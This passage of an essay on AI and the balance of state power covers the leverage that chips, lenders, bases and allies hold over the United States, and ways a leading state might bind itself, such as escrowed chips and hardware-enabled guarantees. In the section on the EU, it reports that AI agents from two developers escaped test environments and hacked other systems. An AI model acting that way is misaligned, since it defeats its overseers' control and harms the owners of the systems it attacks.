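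AI might eventually weaken this leverage by finding substitutes for scarce materials or by designing and running mines, refineries and chip plants at home. But these facilities take years to build, and machines would have to do the building as well as the planning. Meanwhile, every new data centre needs more chips and metals, so the race for AI will probably increase the United States' dependence on its suppliers before reducing it.

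China's newer controls on AI itself give it less power over the United States. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, but AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology that is already public and does not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps. A country that already has better models will lose little from these limits. Countries that rely on Chinese AI have more reason to worry, since they could become as dependent on China as others are on the United States.

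### Lenders and customers

Foreigners hold roughly $9 trillion of American government debt, and when investors sell, the government has to pay more to borrow. After Trump announced high tariffs on nearly every country on 2 April 2025, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds rose from about 4 to 4.5 per cent within days. On 9 April he suspended most of the increases for 90 days, remarking that people had been getting "a little queasy" about the bond market. AI could free a government from this pressure if it raised tax revenue so much that the government no longer needed new borrowing. Very fast growth could also increase the pressure for a while, because companies competing to borrow for data centres would drive interest rates up. Bond investors were protecting their own money when they objected to tariffs that might cause a recession, and they would not necessarily object to an injustice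 that was profitable.

Foreign governments have a more deliberate kind of leverage, because they can set conditions for selling to customers in their countries. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly in December. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

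The Commission has a legal right to apply published standards and can penalize violations, so this is the closest outsiders come to holding American AI accountable in Grant and Keohane's sense. But the Commission's authority here covers companies, not the American government. Some lawyers also argue that the law exempts testing done for research. And Washington has punished European regulators before. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Union's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.

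A bigger American AI lead would reduce Europe's leverage over American AI companies, although they would still value European customers. Europe could exclude American models with little harm to itself if they were only slightly better than the alternatives. But if European companies could not compete without them, a ban would hurt Europe more than it hurt OpenAI, and the United States could itself threaten to withhold the models. Europe's best protection is therefore to have other suppliers, including Chinese ones and its own.

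### Bases and intelligence

The American armed forces rely on other countries' territory. Radars in Greenland and northern England detect missiles, and a station at Pine Gap in Australia controls spy satellites. Host countries can refuse permission, but that usually makes an operation harder without stopping it. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the United States invaded from the south instead.

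Allies can also stop sharing intelligence. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence with the United States about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American attacks on the boats were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied the report, and the attacks continued.

AI can already translate and sort intercepted messages, work that once took rooms full of analysts, and autonomous aircraft and ships with enough range could do without some foreign airfields and ports. Geography would still matter. During the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines partly by listening at the narrow passages between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, using underwater microphones that fed stations in Iceland and Wales. A much larger network of sensors for hunting Russian submarines would need access to the same waters. Trying to escape nuclear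 retaliation could therefore make the United States more dependent on its allies, unless satellites alone could track the submarines.

### Signs that all leverage was going

A state can escape some of this leverage and still have to bargain. If it no longer needed Turkish bases, it would have less reason to listen to Turkey, but it would still need chips from Taiwan. Countries would lose their protection at different times, and those with only one thing to withhold would lose it first. A country with as little leverage as Nicaragua had in the 1980s would hardly be affected.

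The table separates a partial loss of leverage from a nearly complete one.

| Source of leverage | Signs of a partial loss | Signs of a nearly complete loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Better tracking of some submarines, defences that stop a small attack | Constant tracking of every submarine and mobile launcher, tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, no effective response from rivals |
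| Chips and minerals | More chip plants and refineries at home | Domestic industry that can build all its own machines, including the ones that make chips |
| Lenders | Smaller deficits | No need to borrow abroad, even in a crisis or a war |
| Customers | Foreign sales shrink as a share of AI companies' income | The government bans most AI exports and the economy keeps accelerating |
| Bases and intelligence | Fewer troops abroad | Foreign radar and relay stations close with no loss of coverage |

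None of the signs in the last column is visible in December 2026. The United States still sells advanced chips to its main rival, and according to Pimpale it will not launch the first satellite of its planned radar constellation until 2028. A state would need most of these changes at once to escape every kind of pressure. For example, a country with a perfect missile shield would still have to take China's wishes into account if it bought its magnets from China.

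A government's independence from its own workers and soldiers would also matter, because if it still needed them, it might have to listen when they objected to how it treated foreigners.

Rivals could see some of these changes coming, because thousands of interceptors in orbit or a new national chip industry would take years to build and be impossible to hide. But Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a sudden improvement in how well AI analyses data a state already collects could be almost invisible from outside. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead and by how much. A weaker state might then lose its deterrent without knowing it, or wrongly believe it had lost it and attack while it thought it still could. This gives a leading state a reason to reassure its rivals early.

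## Whether a state can bind itself before it becomes dominant

In 1990 West Germany wanted to unite with East Germany, where the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 soldiers. All four countries that had occupied Germany in 1945 had to agree. In the treaty that allowed unification, Germany repeated its promise to have no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and agreed to limit its armed forces to 370,000 people. Russia lost much of its leverage over Germany when its last soldiers left in 1994. Germany has kept both promises, though its allies and voters gave it other reasons to keep them.

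A state that is about to become dominant could make a similar bargain. While other countries can still withhold chips, refuse bases or threaten retaliation, they can demand limits on what it will do once it is dominant. The leading state has a reason to agree, because rivals who expect to be at its mercy might attack while they still can.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

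The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up options can make a bargainer stronger. He wrote, in a line that Patell and Guest quote, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. Promises can work the same way, since a state that cannot attack its neighbours gives them less reason to attack it first.

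Hobbes thought that a man bound only to himself could always release himself. An army that burns the bridge behind it escapes this objection because it cannot quickly rebuild the bridge. A state with very advanced AI would have trouble finding a commitment that it could not quickly reverse.

### What a promise has to cost

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise about AI. They want it to show that it would not "trample" its adversaries, meaning attack their survival, even if AI made this easy. They argue that this would serve the United States' own interests and would not be a favour to its adversaries. A war with a near-equal would badly damage the United States even if it won, so it would benefit from making one less likely.

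This promise is narrow, because a country that kept it perfectly could still mine a small neighbour's harbours or punish an international court. Since the motive for making it is fear of attack, countries too weak to attack would have to hope that the United States included them anyway.

Even the narrow promise is hard to make believable. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might be trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Something like this happened to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. The United States left the treaty in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russia called the decision a mistake and renounced another arms treaty, which had never come into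 force.

A state's intentions can change as well as its power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, because the models they draw on treat a state as having a fixed "type", such as restrained or aggressive. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Even if a state's leaders stayed the same, they might become more aggressive as dominance came within reach. Nobody has ever held that much power, so their past conduct would be a poor guide to how they would use it.

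A state can support its promise by taking on costs, which Patell and Guest divide into four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research |
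| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets deposited with a third party |

A version of their model with made-up numbers shows why these losses differ. Suppose a rival can start a preventive war, in which each side would lose 20. If the rival holds back, the leading state becomes dominant and can trample it, which would mean a loss of 100 for the rival. An aggressive state would gain 60 by trampling its rival, and a restrained state would gain nothing.

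Suppose the leading state tries to prove its good intentions by paying a sunk cost, and its rival will attack if it doesn't pay. A restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the same loss of 20 and also gain 60 later. An aggressive state would therefore match any payment a restrained state was willing to make, so the rival would learn nothing from it. Installments have the same defect, because the state owes them whether or not it mistreats other states.

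Tying hands can work because the state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 60, even an aggressive state gains nothing by breaking its promise, so the rival does not need to know which kind of state it faces. But somebody has to impose the penalty. American voters might not care, and other countries normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state, but a dominant state might not need those dealings. Patell and Guest think that some penalty would remain, because the United States might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, but they doubt that this would be enough.

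A refundable deposit of at least 60 would have the same effect without relying on anyone's disapproval. This makes reducible costs more promising, if the state can be persuaded to deposit that much and cannot take it back at will.

In one special case, a penalty can also reveal what a state intends. An aggressive state might hate leaving its advantage unused so much that it would rather fight a war now. It would then refuse to make the promise, and its refusal would show that it is aggressive. With these numbers, this would happen only if the state lost at least 20 by leaving its advantage unused and the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 80.

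The rival loses 20 if it attacks and 100 if it waits and is trampled, so it does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of being trampled at 20 per cent or less. Patell and Guest use this condition to show how a possible change of intentions can make a promise ineffective. If the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive, it attacks.

This conclusion does not quite follow from their own model, because a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government would also stop one that recently became aggressive. A change of government matters if the penalty was already too small, or if the new leaders want dominance more than anyone expected. Either seems likely enough to worry rivals.

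The same condition suggests that nuclear weapons make reassurance less necessary. If the rival would lose 90 in a preventive war, it would attack only if its chance of being trampled exceeded 90 per cent. The rival would hardly feel safe, but the leading state would have less reason to offer it anything.

### Taking the option away

A state could try to make it impossible for itself to trample others, rather than attach penalties to doing so. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that refuse to use those abilities even when their operators ask.

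Dangerous abilities may appear in AI systems on their own as the systems become more capable in general, so developers would have to find and remove them. Nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably refuse dangerous requests. A system limited to harmless research might still invent something with military uses, which the armed forces could then use without any help from AI. Blocking every such invention would mean giving up much of the value of advanced AI.

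Rivals would also have to believe the guarantee. They would need evidence that the American systems they knew about were harmless, and that the United States had no others. They might have to track most of the country's large computing facilities to rule out others. American developers would not want foreign inspectors to learn how their best systems worked.

A further difficulty is that a harmless AI system might help to build a dangerous one, since AI systems already help to build their successors. Patell and Guest consider training each system to refuse to help unless its successor would carry the same guarantee. But this would have to work through many generations of AI, and it would make the systems harder to correct if their makers had given them bad goals. Anthropic asks its Claude models not to resist correction for much the same reason. A method that could permanently lock in respect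 for sovereignty could also be used to lock in something worse.

### Chips held abroad

Governments have occasionally used escrow, an old business device in which a third party holds a deposit. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England under Algeria's control. Algeria released the money once Iran had freed 52 American hostages. That exchange was over almost at once, but a promise not to abuse dominance has to last as long as the dominance does.

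If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing something it could keep using while it was on deposit, such as AI chips. The United States would place a large number of them in a country it did not control and operate them remotely. If it trampled a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them.

The deposit would have to be very large and would probably have to grow with the American economy. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artifacts as something AI could not make more plentiful, but it seems very unlikely that a government would give up world domination to recover even the Declaration of Independence.

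The United States might also take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it saw the United States attack another country, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. But a host too weak to resist such a strike might be reluctant to destroy the chips, and a stronger host might use them as leverage in unrelated disputes.

Escrow is still the proposal closest to accountability. The host would have an agreed standard, a recognized right to judge whether the United States had broken it, and a sanction to impose. A machine that only refused to fire would restrain the United States without giving anyone else a right to judge American conduct.

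### Weapons that only defend

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent them from being used to attack. A missile system, for example, might fire only after its sensors confirmed an enemy attack. If such weapons made up most of the American arsenal, rivals would have less reason to fear an American first strike.

The United States could defeat this arrangement by keeping enough ordinary weapons, secretly building more, or removing the limits. It could also cause the sensors to report a false attack. An enemy would want to hide a real attack from the sensors so that the shields stayed locked. When negotiating the conditions for firing, each side would be tempted to propose ones that it secretly knew how to fake.

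Limits on where a weapon works are easier to check. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that would disable itself on entering an adversary's airspace. But the United States could not use a missile that disabled itself over Russia to retaliate against Russia. It would surely keep some missiles without this limit, and Russia would then have to worry about those.

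A state could also arrange for a machine to punish it automatically. For example, a device might cut the power to military data centres if it detected an American first strike. But enemies would then have a reason to fake evidence of a strike, and the United States could build new data centres without the device.

Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party to the agreement reported a serious violation by Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned. But the procedure was aimed at Iran, and no automatic penalty followed when the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied.

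### Limits built into the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building limits on AI into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitored everything going in and out. This processor could confirm, for instance, that a developer had used less than a set amount of computing power to train a model, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and perhaps destroy the chip.

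The processor could also enforce rules. It might stop running after three months without an update, and accept only updates that a group of states had signed. The state could then not escape the rules by passing a law or electing a new president. This would partly solve the type shift problem, because a new leader would inherit chips that needed other countries' consent to keep running.

Rivals would have to trust the devices. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest including two processors from rival blocs, with the chip working only if both agree. They would also have inspectors test about one device in every thousand in detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. With 100 devices the chance would fall to about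 10 per cent, and they note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model. They would therefore add other safeguards, such as cameras and foreign staff in the factories.

Governments would also have to register the large stocks of ordinary chips that already exist. A state that could make its own chips could leave the arrangement by producing unrestricted ones, but this would take time, giving other countries a chance to react. No country can yet make the most advanced chips entirely by itself, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might deliberately keep it that way.

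States could use the hardware to support different promises. Under what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, the leading state could keep advancing but would promise not to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy offensive weapons that threatened them. Under a balance of power guarantee, it would promise not to get too far ahead. It might accept limits on training, share its best models, or let other major states veto large new projects.

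A leading state would much prefer the first, since it could keep most of the benefits of its lead. Weaker states have good reason to insist on the second, and to do so early, because nobody can list in advance every technology that might defeat a nuclear deterrent. By the time a new one appeared, the weaker states might be too far behind to demand anything.

Preserving a balance of power avoids the problem of trusting a dominant state, because no state becomes dominant. But it requires the leader to give up far more, and it may not last. For example, limits on the computing power used for training do not stop researchers from finding better methods. A balance also protects mainly the states that are part of it. The balance between Athens and Sparta did not protect Melos, for instance. Shared rules could give smaller countries some say if the major powers let them sign.

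The technology is not ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

### How much reassurance rivals need

Patell and Guest do not think the United States could easily reassure a rival that was certain America would become dominant and certain that America wanted to trample it. They say this might require technical breakthroughs as well as a great deal of policy work. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival is unsure whether America will become dominant and unsure what it intends.

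The earlier numbers show why uncertainty helps prevent war. Suppose that China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can produce a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then gain it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would use that advantage to trample China. The combined chance is 10 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent at which China would attack. If China became certain of the first two, the combined chance would rise to 40 per cent. The United States would then have to halve China's estimate of American hostility to prevent a war.

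So modest measures could be enough if they came early. Patell and Guest suggest continuing diplomacy, which would also show whether American intentions were changing, and appointing officials known to be cautious about using force. The Defense Department could promise to use secret AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. It could also stop using a rule that allows it to tell only a few members of Congress about its most secret programmes. But announcing new limits on such weapons might frighten rivals more by convincing them that the weapons were nearly ready.

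This optimism is less comforting for outsiders, because uncertainty makes war less likely whether or not the United States has really bound itself. Weak promises might keep the peace until the United States became dominant, and then fail to restrain it. Patell and Guest partly answer this by noting that the advantage might be temporary, so a promise might need to last only until rivals caught up.

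Other researchers at American think tanks recommend restraint for different reasons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Mazarr doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of targets in the other without nuclear weapons, or would know when to strike. He fears the threat would leave both sides ready to start a war over ambiguous intelligence.

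Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He relies more on dispersing and protecting each country's computing facilities and infrastructure, so that neither country is easy to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to an all-out race. Both proposals preserve some countervailing power, so they depend less on the leader's good intentions. Mazarr's proposal also depends on his forecast that AI will advance in many uneven steps, with no moment at which one country can dominate the rest.

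*AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "restraint" to mean fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy at home. It argues that China's pursuit of AI power is not an existential threat to the United States. A country that followed the paper's advice might start fewer wars, but it would be free to reverse the policy. The paper also calls for drones to replace many soldiers, which would leave fewer people in a position to refuse an order.

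American policy in 2026 does not resemble the restraint that Patell and Guest describe. In January, Defense Department head Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" (quoted in Peter Quaranto's *Rethinking the AI Arms Race*). Patell and Guest see an opening in the defence bill for 2026, which provides for a committee on advanced AI whose duties include proposing safeguards against misuse. The committee could recommend a promise to respect sovereignty, but the bill does not require it to.

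Governments have accepted some narrower limits. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up any power over others by agreeing, and neither can easily check whether the other is complying.

### Dividing power before anyone holds it

The political scientist Daniel Deudney would start earlier, by keeping any one actor from holding so much power. In his book *Bounding Power*, he argues that republican thinkers feared both anarchy, in which nobody restrains violence, and hierarchy, in which a single ruler does. They looked for arrangements in which several powers restrained one another. In a review also titled *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi (2008) places the book within a revival of classical political theory in the study of world politics.

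Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this approach to AI in *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), which treats the control of superintelligence as a problem for republican constitutionalism. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". If that is right, a government that controlled such a system would dominate everyone else even if it promised to use the system kindly. Republicans would want to divide control of the system, or prevent anyone from building it.

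Dividing control of AI within one country would not be enough to protect foreigners. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that a democracy should keep AI decentralized, because China will always be better at centralization and cannot copy pluralism without losing control. Decentralization might protect Americans from their own government. But competing American companies could all sell their systems to the same armed forces, and foreigners would have no vote on how those forces used them.

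The American constitution contains a long-lasting bargain made before power shifted. In 1787 the small states could still refuse to join the union, and they used this leverage to obtain equal votes in the Senate. Under the constitution, no state can lose its equal vote without its consent. California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming, but each still has two senators. The bargain has lasted partly because it gave the small states votes in the government, which they can use to defend it.

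The Cherokee never obtained such a vote. The United States justified removing them with an 1835 treaty that only a small faction of the Cherokee had signed. The treaty entitled the Cherokee to a delegate in the House of Representatives whenever Congress made provision for one. By 2025 Congress had still not done so.
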